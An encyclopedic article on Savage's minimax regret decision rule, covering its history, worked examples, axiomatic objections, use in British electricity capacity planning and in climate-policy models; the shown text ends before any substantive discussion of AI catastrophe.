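# Savage's minimax regret rule and its use in arguments about climate and AI catastrophe

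## The rule and its origin, 1948 to 1954

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the decision maker can list the ways the world might turn out but has no credible or agreed probabilities for them, a condition economists call deep or Knightian uncertainty. For each option, the decision maker works out the most its result could fall short of the best result available in the same circumstances, then chooses the option for which that shortfall is smallest. The rule came out of work in economics and statistics between 1948 and 1954, chiefly by the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans and the American statistician Leonard Savage. Writers on climate policy later took it up, and it now appears in arguments about catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

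A few terms make the rule exact. An act is one of the options open to the decision maker, and the menu is the set of acts under comparison. A state is one way the world might turn out to be, outside the decision maker's control. Each act has a payoff in each state, written u(a, s) for act a in state s, and higher is better. The regret of act a in state s is then

r(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s),

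where b runs over every act on the menu. Regret in this sense is a difference between two payoffs, not an emotion. It is zero for the best act in a state and positive for any worse one. Minimax regret means choosing the act for which the maximum of r(a, s) over all states is smallest.

The nearest rival to minimax regret is maximin, which chooses the act whose worst payoff is highest. Maximin requires only a ranking of payoffs from worse to better, while minimax regret also requires that the differences between payoffs be comparable. A person who has probabilities for the states would ordinarily choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of an act's payoffs weighted by the probability of each state. Equal weighting, also called the principle of insufficient reason, is the case of expected value in which every state gets the same probability because nothing favours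 one over another.

### Three acts, three verdicts

The rules can lead to completely different choices even in a very small problem. In the table below, act A gives a good result only in the first state, act C gives the same result in both, and act B lies in between.

| Act | Payoff, first state | Payoff, second state | Mean payoff | Worst payoff | Regret, first state | Regret, second state | Largest regret |
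|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Equal weighting picks A, with a mean of 8. Maximin picks C, which guarantees 6. Minimax regret picks B, because B is never more than 4 short of the best available, while A can be 6 short and C 10.

Now suppose the decision maker assigns probability p to the second state. The expected payoffs are 16(1 − p) for A, 12 − 9p for B and 6 for C. A is best when p is below 4/7 (about 57%), B is best between 4/7 and 2/3 (about 67%), and C is best above 2/3. Minimax regret chooses B, so it agrees with expected value only when p is in B's range, which is less than ten percentage points wide.

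The two rules disagree because minimax regret ranks acts only by their largest regret. Measuring regret instead of payoff would not by itself change the ranking. The best payoff in each state is the same for every act, so the act with the lowest *average* regret is always the act with the highest average payoff.

Minimax regret differs from maximin because gains and losses that occur regardless of the choice do not affect regret. Subtracting 10 from all three payoffs in the first state, to represent a loss that no choice could prevent, leaves every regret in the table unchanged, so B still wins. Maximin switches from C to B, because C's worst payoff is now −4. Savage (1972) gives a puzzle with the same feature in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. One of three coins differs in denomination from the other two, and a player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or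 a dime. The player pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, pays 8 for a wrong guess, and may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. The tax and the bonus do not affect regret. Guessing by the toss of a fair coin gives an expected regret of 4. Inspecting a coin at random and guessing the opposite denomination gives 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so the rule favours paying to inspect a coin.

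### Two acts and two states

Many practical arguments involve only two acts (do something or don't) and two states (the danger is real or it isn't). Suppose the first act's payoff is higher by a in one state and the second act's is higher by b in the other. Here a and b are amounts, no longer acts.

If the decision maker cannot mix the two acts, minimax regret always agrees with equal weighting. The first act's regrets are 0 and b, and the second act's are a and 0, so minimax regret selects the first act when a is larger than b and the second when b is larger. Equal weighting gives the same result because the first act's mean payoff exceeds the second's by (a − b)/2. Both rules therefore depend only on the sizes of a and b. If A and C are the only acts considered from the table, A is better by 10 in the first state and C is better by 6 in the second, so both rules choose A. Maximin chooses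 C.

So in a problem with two acts and two states, a person who declines to state any probability and applies minimax regret will act just like a person who gives the states even odds. This equivalence may no longer hold when a third act is added. In the full table the two rules give different results, and minimax regret favors B over A only because C is available. Later critics objected to this menu dependence.

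A different answer appears if the decision maker can mix the acts. Let the second act have a share q and the first act the remaining 1 − q, and let payoffs be linear, meaning that a mixture pays the weighted average of its parts in each state. No mixture can beat the better act in a given state, so the benchmark for regret does not move. The mixture's regret is qa in the state that favours the first act and (1 − q)b in the state that favours the second. Raising q increases the one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is as small as possible where they are equal:

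qa = (1 − q)b, which gives q = b/(a + b).

The largest regret is then ab/(a + b), which is less than either a or b. With A and C, C's share is 6/16, and the regret is 3.75 in both states, compared with 6 for A alone. Savage derived the same shares in 1954 by treating the problem as a two-player game.

Savage had random mixtures in mind. A reader who can't decide between two detective stories in a rental library can toss a coin, which adds a third option. The reader still goes home with one book, and the formula uses the expected regret over the toss. Splitting a budget between two programmes is another kind of mixture. There, linearity is a substantive assumption, and it is false wherever half the money buys much more or much less than half the benefit. If payoffs are linear, neither kind of mixture helps someone who has probabilities. As Savage observed, a weighted average cannot exceed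 its largest term, so no mixture has a higher expected value than the best option in it.

### Wald's minimax and Savage's revision

Savage's rule began as an interpretation of one proposed by Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. Wald treated statistics as choosing actions under uncertainty, while most of his colleagues thought of it as drawing inferences. According to Giocoli's history of the period, *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald proposed as early as 1939 that a statistician with no prior probabilities should use the procedure whose maximum risk, or expected loss, is smallest. In the 1940s he connected this idea to John von Neumann's theory of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Wald's version, the statistician picks a procedure and Nature picks the state of the world. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want anything, but thought it "perhaps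 not unreasonable" to behave as though Nature wanted the risk to be as large as possible.

Wald made only a modest case for the minimax rule. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* as calling a minimax solution, in general, "a reasonable solution", and Giocoli stresses that much of the rule's appeal to Wald lay in the theorems it made possible. Wald's "loss" was payoff with the sign reversed, so minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest payoff, the rule known as maximin.

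The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked Savage for an informal exposition of Wald's book. Savage finished it before Wald died in an air crash in December 1950, and the journal printed it in 1951. Giocoli reports that Savage defined the loss from an act in a given state as the most one could have earned in that state minus what the act earns there, which is regret as defined above, and stated the minimax principle in terms of it. Savage wrote that the version based on negative payoffs was ultra-pessimistic and that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". His main objection was that a person following that version could be unable to learn, because in some problems no amount of evidence would change the choice.

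The 1954 book illustrates the complaint with a ladder that may be dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a value of −1 in either state. Using it has a value of −10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and 1 if it is sound. The maximin choice is to throw it away. If a free test gives the right answer nine times in ten, following it yields an expected −1.9 when the ladder is defective. This is worse than the certain −1, so the maximin choice is still to throw the ladder away, and the same holds for any test that might pass a defective ladder. Savage found this absurd. Without the test, the largest regret is 2 for discarding the ladder and 9 for using it, so minimax regret favors discarding it if the choice must be made without randomizing. Following the test is better than either act by this rule, because its expected regret is only 0.9 if the ladder is defective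 and 0.2 if it is sound.

The example is a good argument against maximin where evidence is easy to get, as it is in most problems a statistician faces. It has less force where no test is available, because the two rules then give the same advice about the ladder. Savage also thought that the familiar objection to minimax, that it treats nature as malevolent, rested on confusing regret with negative payoff. That seems only partly right, because minimax regret excludes losses that no act could have prevented but still judges each act by its worst case.

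Savage wrote that everyone but himself seemed to think he had originated the version based on regret, but he maintained that Wald had more than foreshadowed it. Wald considered problems typical when the best available payoff was zero in every state, and in such problems regret equals the negative of the payoff. In conversation, however, Wald called the idea Savage's invention and said he was "tentatively sympathetic" to it.

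Savage's discussion of who came first considers only himself and Wald. But *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (Niehans, 1948), an article on how prices form under uncertain expectations, predates Savage's review, and later economists count it as a source of the same rule. Sinn (1980) attributes the minimax regret principle jointly to Niehans and Savage and lists it, with Wald's rule, among the classical rules that require no probabilities. Some German-language teaching calls it the Niehans-Savage rule. The attribution covers only the criterion, not the random mixtures or the treatment of evidence that surround it in Savage's work, and Niehans was not writing about statistical method. Niehans and Savage were both in the United States at the time. Dodis, a database on Swiss diplomatic history, lists Niehans as an attaché at the Swiss embassy in Washington from January 1947 to March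 1949. This does not show that Savage knew the article, and his remark about credit suggests that his own circle did not.

Savage objected to the word "regret", which others had proposed for the quantity he called loss and which now gives the rule its name. He thought the word was "charged with emotion" and liable to mislead. People feel regret after finding out what they missed, but the quantity in the formula exists whether or not the decision maker ever learns the true state. Manski similarly describes maximum regret as shorthand for the maximum sub-optimality of a decision across the possible states.

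### A rule for people who disagree

Savage thought a categorical defence of the rule "definitely out of the question", and later gave up minimax rules altogether. He illustrated the problem with an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Since a and b are equal, the formula gives each act a share of one half, so a person following the rule would toss a coin over whether to take the bet. Yet almost anyone in 1954 would have thought betting against obsolescence a sound investment. Savage suggested that the rule was tolerable when the largest regret it left was small compared with what other serious candidates put at risk. A person could then answer a confident adviser that the cautious act could lose at most a modest, known amount, while the adviser's favourite had no such limit.

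His more original argument concerned groups. By this time Savage held that a single person always has probabilities of some kind, however vague, and so is never in complete ignorance. But the members of a group may hold different probabilities and still have to act together. Giocoli finds the argument already in the 1951 review, where Savage recommended acting so that the "greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" is as small as possible. Savage developed it in his 1954 book, where the members value results the same way and differ only in their probabilities, as jurors are supposed to. Each member calculates the expected payoff of every act and how far it falls short of the expected payoff of the act that member thinks best. The group then adopts the act whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest.

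Formally, this is minimax regret with people in place of states. Suppose one committee member gives the second state in the table a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 3/4. The first expects 8 from A, 7.5 from B and 6 from C. The second expects 4, 5.25 and 6. A falls 2 short of the second member's best option, and C falls 2 short of the first member's. B falls short by 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. B is an attractive compromise, and the committee can choose it without deciding whose probability is correct.

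Evidence can greatly reduce what each person expects to lose by such a compromise, even when it changes no one's mind. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, Paul is certain that 55% voted against it, and no sample could persuade either of them otherwise. They must place a joint bet on the majority, and may first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Under the rule, they agree in advance to bet with the majority of the sample. Without the sample, they could do no better than toss a coin. With it, each sees a chance of only about 0.0008 that the sample will point the wrong way, so both can gladly accept the plan.

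Savage himself listed the rule's weaknesses. Members might lie about their probabilities to pull the result their way. Once the ballots are in, one of the two will probably want to break the agreement, and members who never actually met to make it owe it little loyalty. He also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", since the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference to its influence. In the committee example, a new member who is certain of the first state would lose nothing from A, 4 from B and 10 from C. Adding that member makes the largest shortfalls 2 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, so the group switches from B to A. Adding a thousand more members who put the probability of the second state at 3/4 would not switch it back. In the scientific cases Savage cared about, the group was often fictitious, and a single investigator decided which opinions in the field were reasonable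 enough to count.

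## Objections, axioms and defences since 1954

Removing an act that minimax regret would not choose can reverse its choice between two others. In the earlier table, with payoffs of 16 and 0 for A, 12 and 3 for B, and 6 and 6 for C, the rule picks B. Removing C lowers the best payoff in the second state from 6 to 3, so A's largest regret falls from 6 to 3. B's largest regret is still 4, so the rule now picks A.

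| Act | Largest regret, full menu | Largest regret without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10 | – |

The rule now picks A, although the payoffs of A and B are the same as before. This menu dependence violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two acts not depend on whether a third, unchosen act is available. Expected value and maximin meet this requirement because they score each act only by its own payoffs, while an act's regret also depends on the other acts available. More strangely, the rule picks A in a choice between A and B, and in a choice between A and C (largest regret 6 against 10), but picks B when all three are available.

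Herman Chernoff, a statistician who had written his doctoral thesis under Wald, noticed the problem in about 1949 while working at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (Bather 1996), he described a person who picks a from a, b, c and d, then switches to b on learning that d is unavailable. This violates a requirement he took from Kenneth Arrow's work on how groups can rank options, that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. Savage argued for a while that such cases showed how good the rule was, then conceded and suggested that they look instead at the work of Bruno de Finetti, who treated probability as a person's degree of belief.

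Savage discussed the objection that adding an option can change the rule's choice among the others in his 1954 book, where he compared the rule's user to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. He accepted that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best act, but said that nobody he knew of claimed it did. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases in which "best" has no workable meaning. In his view, anyone who can rank all acts consistently, and who always prefers an act that would be preferable whether or not some event occurs, already has probabilities in effect. Savage also thought it natural for a group's choice to depend on the menu. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose is available. This seems right for a committee, whose members' complaints depend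 on what each of them gave up, but it is less convincing for one person who has to explain why an option they rejected changed their choice.

Pairwise comparisons can even run in a circle. Take three new acts and three states:

| Act | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only D and E are available, the best payoffs in the three states are 3, 1 and 3. D's largest regret is 3 and E's is 2, so E wins. F beats E and D beats F by the same margin. When all three acts are available, each has a largest regret of 3 and the rule is indifferent. The cycle is therefore a danger mainly for organisations that eliminate options in rounds, because whoever sets the order of the rounds can determine the winner. Anderson and Zachary (2022) construct a similar cycle in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*.

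### What the axioms establish

Chernoff responded by listing the properties that an objective scientist should require of a decision rule. He recalled in a memoir, *A career in statistics*, that no rule had all of them when the number of states was finite. If he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to weight the states equally. He concluded that there "could be no objective way of doing science", and held the results back for several years before *Econometrica* published them in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had already taken the axioms for his own rule, proposed in 1951, from an earlier discussion paper of Chernoff's.

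Equal weighting also has a defect, because the option it favours depends on how finely someone divides the states. Suppose an analyst splits the second state of the A/B/C table into two, using a detail that affects none of the payoffs. Each of the three states now has a probability of one third, so the original second state has two thirds. A's mean payoff falls from 8 to about 5.3, and B and C tie at 6. If the analyst splits the state into three instead, C has the highest mean. Minimax regret picks B in every case, because duplicating a state does not change any option's maximum regret.

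Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954, tested the rules against conditions of this kind. Three of them separate the rules neatly:

| Change to the problem | Equal weighting | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a state into two identical ones | Ranking can change | No effect | No effect |
| Add an act to the menu | No effect | No effect | Ranking can change |
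| Add the same amount to every payoff in one state | No effect | Ranking can change | No effect |

Each rule fails one test. A user therefore has to decide which failure matters least in the problem at hand.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that no rule can pass the first two tests if it also meets three modest conditions. First, two acts must rank equally if they differ only in that their payoffs in two states are swapped, and neither state is more probable than the other. Second, rankings must be transitive. Third, an act that is never worse than another, and is better in some state, must rank above it.

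The proof starts with two acts paying (2, 1) and (1, 2), which must rank equally because they differ only by a swap of states. If the second state is split in two, the acts become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) and must still rank equally. Adding a third act that pays (2, 2, 1) cannot, by assumption, change that ranking. The third act differs from (1, 2, 2) only by a swap of states, so those two also rank equally. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) then ranks equally with (2, 2, 1), although (2, 2, 1) pays more in the second state and the same in the others.

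Minimax regret produces this tie, since all three acts have a largest regret of 1. Savage's remedy for such ties was to exclude any act that another act on the menu dominates. Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend equal weighting, arguing that if every plausible rule is sensitive to the splitting of states, that sensitivity is a poor reason to reject one of them. The argument works only for people who refuse to give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which supporters of minimax regret have already done.

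Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derived the rule from axioms that include weakened forms of independence. Under one of them, as Anderson and Zachary explain, adding an act that is no better in any state than the best existing act must not change the choice, unless the new act is itself chosen. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom because the new act does not change the best payoff in any state. For example, adding an act that pays 10 and 5 to the A/B/C table would not affect the choice of B. The axiom does not apply to C, which is the best act in the second state.

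Stoye also proposed to identify ambiguity, the lack of settled probabilities, with failures of independence. On that view, menu dependence reflects deep uncertainty in a person's choices and need not be a mistake. The axioms make clear what a user of the rule accepts, but they give someone troubled by the deletion of C little reason to accept it. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried to improve on the rule by iterating it. The iterated rule has eight desirable properties, which no common rule has together, but only in problems that meet certain conditions. Nordbrock gave examples to show that those conditions are needed.

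Anderson and Zachary proved that changing how regrets are combined cannot remove menu dependence unless the rule in effect uses probabilities. Suppose there are at least three acts, and a rule ranks them by some continuous function of their regrets that never rewards a larger regret. If the rule is not menu dependent, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. This is because improving a third act in one state can raise the other two acts' regrets in that state by the same amount. If this may never change how those two rank, only the differences between their regrets can matter, so each state ends up with a constant weight, and these weights act as probabilities.

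### Distance from the best choice

The economist Charles Manski has been the rule's most persistent recent defender. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026), Dominitz and Manski restate his case that maximum regret measures an act's "maximum distance from optimality across states". For predictions penalised by squared error, maximum regret equals maximum mean square error, which statisticians already use. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, put the idea as a guarantee: if an act's maximum regret is 2, a person who chooses it and then learns the true state cannot gain more than 2 by switching.

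That is useful to know about a decision, and maximin does not provide it. But "optimality" here means the best act on the menu, so the feature that makes the measure attractive also makes it menu dependent. Dominitz and Manski make a limited claim for it. They hold that there is no uniquely correct way to choose among undominated acts, and that in decision theory none of the main rules counts as more intelligent than the others.

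The rule can also choose an act that has a lower expected payoff than some alternative, whatever the probabilities of the states. Suppose three acts pay (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1) in two possible states. Their largest regrets are 5, 5 and 4, so the rule picks the third if the decision maker cannot randomise. But under any probabilities, one of the first two acts has an expected payoff of at least 2.5, while the third pays 1. Anderson and Zachary give a three-state example with the same property. Tossing a coin between the first two acts cuts the largest expected regret to 2.5 and removes the difficulty, though a public authority might struggle to defend choosing a power station that way.

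### Learning from data

A second defence, familiar from Savage's ladder, is that minimax regret makes use of evidence that maximin can tell a person to ignore. Savage also reported a starker case from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown, and must then name a number x between 0 and 1. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the next toss is heads and x² if it is tails, so the expected penalty is

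(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Naming 1/2 gives a loss of exactly 1/4 whatever p is. Any other policy has a higher expected loss if the coin is fair, so the maximin policy is to name 1/2 every time, even after 100 heads in 100 tosses. Regret excludes the term p(1 − p), which does not depend on the number named, x, and leaves only (x − p)². After 100 tosses, the minimax regret policy has an expected regret of about 0.002 for every p, while always naming 1/2 has a regret of up to 0.25.

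*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo 2026) relies on the same contrast. Its decision maker begins with, say, even odds on two states and receives signals of unknown quality, anywhere from useless (right half the time) to perfect. Under maximin the worst case is a useless signal, so the decision maker disregards the data. Minimax regret also counts the loss from ignoring a good signal. Regret here is the squared gap between the decision maker's belief and the belief they would hold if they knew the signal's quality. After one signal in favour of a state, the right belief in that state would be 1/2 if the signal was useless and 1 if it was perfect, and minimax regret gives 3/4.

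This caution makes learning slower. If the quality of the signals is fixed and better than useless, the decision maker eventually learns the truth. But Che and colleagues find that the error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n), where n is the number of signals and C is a constant, whereas it shrinks exponentially in n for someone who knows the quality. In large samples the decision maker always draws too weak a conclusion from the evidence, because the rule guards against signals that are almost useless. The argument is strong against maximin, but it doesn't show that minimax regret is better than expected value, since a person who put probabilities on the quality of the signals would also use the data.

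Savage credited Herman Rubin with an objection that also uses the coin. Suppose we want to estimate p, with a squared-error penalty. The natural estimate is the proportion of heads in the sample. The minimax regret estimate moves that proportion slightly towards 1/2, where the proportion's expected penalty is largest. With 100,000 tosses this reduces the largest expected penalty by about 0.6%, but makes the estimate worse whenever p is more than about 0.04 from 1/2. Few people would accept that trade unless they had some reason to think the coin nearly fair, and such a reason is a judgement about probability. Savage considered the objection valid and called the rule at best a rule of thumb.

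By the second edition of his book, in 1972, Savage had given up on minimax regret. He had originally planned to justify the standard statistical methods of the day in terms of personal probability, a project Giocoli calls a fiasco by Savage's own admission. In the new preface, Savage wrote that the book takes up one method after another and "reluctantly admits that justification has not been found". He listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices", along with almost all tail-area tests, which include most conventional significance tests. Chernoff was less settled, telling Bather that the Bayesian position had won on philosophical grounds but that people are not capable of carrying out the procedure it demands. Minimax regret has remained in use where that procedure is impractical.

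### Least worst regret in infrastructure planning

Planners of power networks and other long-lived infrastructure often call the rule least worst regret, and call the states scenarios. Anderson and Zachary, who study its behaviour in this setting, explain its appeal to public bodies. These bodies' decisions can make or cost firms large sums, so they want a clear procedure that gives no impression of favouritism, and the rule spares them from defending a set of probabilities. It also ignores costs that a decision about generating capacity cannot affect, such as the hydrogen infrastructure that Britain would need if homes switched to hydrogen heating. Those costs could dominate the result under minimax cost, the version of maximin that planners apply to total costs.

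Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two scenarios and three acts, drawing each of the six costs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimax cost gave an average cost of 12/35, or 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286 in simulation. Both averages assume that the two scenarios are equally likely, which makes equal weighting the best possible rule. Equal weighting would average 0.325, so minimax regret closes about four fifths of the gap between minimax cost and the best possible average. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about problems in which one scenario is much less likely than the other.

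Menu dependence matters in practice when firms supply the options. Anderson and Zachary proved that if an act is strictly the best in some scenario, someone can always design a new option that makes the rule choose that act. In the A/B/C table, suppose the firm behind C submits a decoy that pays 0 in the first state and 14 in the second. The best payoff in the second state rises from 6 to 14, and the largest regrets become 14 for A, 11 for B, 10 for C and 16 for the decoy, so the rule chooses C. The decoy need not be a serious proposal, as long as the planner has to count it. For planners worried about gaming, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each act against the median result in a scenario instead of the best, which would make this kind of manipulation harder.

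The rule can give inconsistent recommendations even without manipulation. In one of their examples, a planner may carry out any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. The rule selects Y alone, but if Z is unavailable it selects X and Y. Removing Z, which the rule had not selected, therefore changes the decision on X. In a second example there are two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in the other if it does not. If each project is considered separately, the rule approves both, because the largest regret is 3 for building and 4 for not building. If they are considered together, it approves only one, because building both has a largest regret of 6 and building one has a largest regret of 4. Two departments that each decided on one project would therefore build more than a single ministry deciding on both.

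The list of scenarios matters at least as much as the menu of options. When a decision consists of setting n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n transmission links, and the costs are well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, and the planner could delete the others without changing it. Yes-or-no decisions can depend on more scenarios. Anderson and Zachary describe a choice among three projects with five scenarios in which deleting any one scenario changes the result.

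Each year, Great Britain's electricity system operator, then National Grid ESO, recommended how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. In its 2015 report, it applied minimax regret to five main scenarios for the winter of 2019–20 and fourteen variations on them, such as harsher weather. It valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. Buying more capacity raises the regret in scenarios where demand turns out low and reduces it where demand turns out high. The minimax regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts, where the regrets in the two most extreme scenarios were equal, and the other seventeen scenarios did not affect it.

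So the planners avoided choosing probabilities, but their answer depended on which two extreme scenarios they had listed. Anderson and Zachary presented this analysis to National Grid, and it became the basis for a detailed sensitivity study in the 2017 report, which found that year's recommendation robust. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts still expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. When Anderson and Zachary published in 2022, the operator was still using minimax regret for its capacity recommendations and had also built the rule into its annual assessment of which network reinforcements to begin.

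As a compromise, they propose letting planners make partial statements about probability. A planner might state only that each extreme scenario is less likely than the central scenario it varies, and then minimise the largest *expected* regret over all the probabilities consistent with that statement. Even weak statements can change the decision. Suppose, in the A/B/C table, that the planner says only that the second state is no more likely than the first. A's expected regret is then at most 3, while B's can still reach 4 and C's 10, so the choice moves from B to A.

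## Climate policy and the precautionary principle, 1990s to 2026

The precautionary principle is a family of principles about serious harms that are possible but not proven. Weak forms hold that lack of certainty is no reason to delay prevention. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage, but only for cost-effective measures. Strong forms require that the harm be prevented, or put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Weak forms rule out very little, since a planner who maximises expected value also acts on harms that are merely probable. Strong forms constrain decisions much more, but their defenders must explain why the worst outcome should override everything else.

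In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a version of the precautionary principle based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had defended maximin for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. In his illustration, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take B. Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

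The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Cutting emissions fast enough to exclude the worst case could make energy much more expensive, and the people this made poorer would care about the loss. Where the condition does hold, minimax regret usually leads to the same choice as maximin. If one event decides the outcome of both of Gardiner's options, the largest possible regret from choosing B is $50, while the largest from choosing A is the loss of a life.

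Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different choices when precautions are expensive. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 8 if the danger is real. Maximin favors the precaution because the worst outcome is a loss of 5 with it and 8 without it. Minimax regret favors going without it, because the precaution has a regret of 5 if the danger is not real, while going without it has a regret of only 3 if the danger is real. Maximin and strong precaution are based only on the worst outcome, while minimax regret also counts the cost of precautions that prove unnecessary.

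### When the policy might fail

In *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, a working paper from the Australian National University, Clarke (2015) drops the assumption made so far that the precaution is certain to work. Cutting emissions (mitigation) costs C, and severe climate change causes a loss of L.

| | Severe change, mitigation works | No severe change | Severe change, mitigation fails |
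|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the world mitigates | C | C | C + L |
| Cost if it does not | L | 0 | L |
| Regret if the world mitigates | 0 | C | C |
| Regret if it does not | L − C | 0 | 0 |

If mitigation has any chance of failing, the worst case is a loss of L whether or not the world mitigates, and mitigating adds its cost, C. Maximin therefore favors not mitigating, however small C is. Clarke concludes that maximin is useless as a basis for precaution unless policies are certain to work. Minimax regret does not count a loss that no choice could have prevented. The largest regret is C for mitigating and L − C for not mitigating, so the rule favors mitigation when L is more than 2C.

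This is an advantage over maximin, but the threshold of 2C implies a judgement about probability. Let p be the probability that climate change is severe and mitigation works. Expected value favours mitigation when pL is greater than C, so minimax regret gives the same recommendation as expected value with p set at one half. Weighting the three states equally would set p at one third and require L to exceed 3C. If L is 4C and p is only 1%, minimax regret supports a policy whose expected benefit is a twenty-fifth of its cost.

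Clarke objects to expected value because a large enough loss L justifies action however small its probability p is, as in Pascal's wager. The same objection applies to his own rule, since it does not use p. He accepts that deciding which states are plausible enough to list involves some kind of probability threshold.

Clarke finds that mitigation passes the maximin test if the world could turn to geoengineering when mitigation fails, and if the cost of mitigation plus the costs and side effects of geoengineering comes to less than L. But this assumes that only a world that had first tried mitigation could use geoengineering. If a world that had done nothing could also use it, its worst case would improve as well, and maximin would again reject mitigation.

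Clarke also applies the rule to single countries, and concludes that each should mitigate if unabated climate change would cost it more than twice as much as its own mitigation. That test seems too easy to meet, because a country's own cuts may prevent only a small part of the damage. Suppose unabated warming would cost a country 10, and would still cost it 8 if it cut its emissions while the rest of the world did not. Its cuts would prevent a loss of only 2, and that is the figure to compare with twice their cost. The rule therefore supports action by the whole world much more readily than action by one country alone.

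### Models of climate and the economy

Economists compare climate policies with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to warming, warming to economic damage, and emission cuts to their cost. *Minimax regret strategies for greenhouse gas abatement* (Loulou and Kanudia, 1999) was an early use of minimax regret in this field. The menu was the set of feasible plans in a model of Québec's energy system, and the states were five possible abatement targets. According to the 1997 working-paper version, the planner learns the target only in the fourth of nine periods, so earlier investments have to serve as a hedge. Only the strictest and loosest targets affected the chosen plan, a pattern similar to that in the capacity recommendations for Great Britain.

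Later studies also treated the science and the economics as uncertain. According to the review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), Iverson (2012) applied the rule to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's widely used model. The possible states of the world differed in climate sensitivity, the size of the damage, and the weight placed on the environment relative to growth. The review calls minimax regret less conservative than maximin. Minimax regret does not always lead to less abatement, however, since in Clarke's example it is maximin that recommends doing nothing.

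Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, used the rule to handle disagreement among climate models. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of several models, which gives each model equal weight without a compelling reason. Manski and his co-authors instead treated six prominent models as six possible states of the world. They considered six abatement paths, one that would be best under each model. Their result is mainly a method for comparing the paths without weighting the models.

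DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, added disagreement about the discount rate, the annual rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits. Damage of 100 a century from now counts as about 37 today at a rate of 1%, but as less than 1 at 5%. They considered seven rates, from 1% to 7%, which with the six climate models made 42 states. They compared 43 policies, consisting of the best path for each state plus no abatement.

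The rule selected a path designed for a rate of 2% under all nine combinations of abatement cost and damage tested. In seven of the nine, the selected path kept peak warming below 2°C. The table gives the largest regrets in the central case for paths designed around one of the six climate models, from the Institut Pierre Simon Laplace in France. Regrets are percentages of the present value of future world output.

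| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Path designed for a 1% rate | 0.51 |
| Path designed for a 2% rate | 0.27 |
| Path designed for a 3% rate | 0.92 |
| Path designed for a 5% rate | 2.85 |
| Path designed for a 7% rate | 5.13 |
| No abatement | 44.2 |

Abating too much never costs more than about half a percent, while abating too little can cost ten times that or more, so the rule selects a rate near the low end of the range rather than the middle rate of 4%. The choice of climate model matters much less. If the rate is known to be 2%, the largest regret for each of the six paths designed for that rate ranges from about 0.08 to 0.33.

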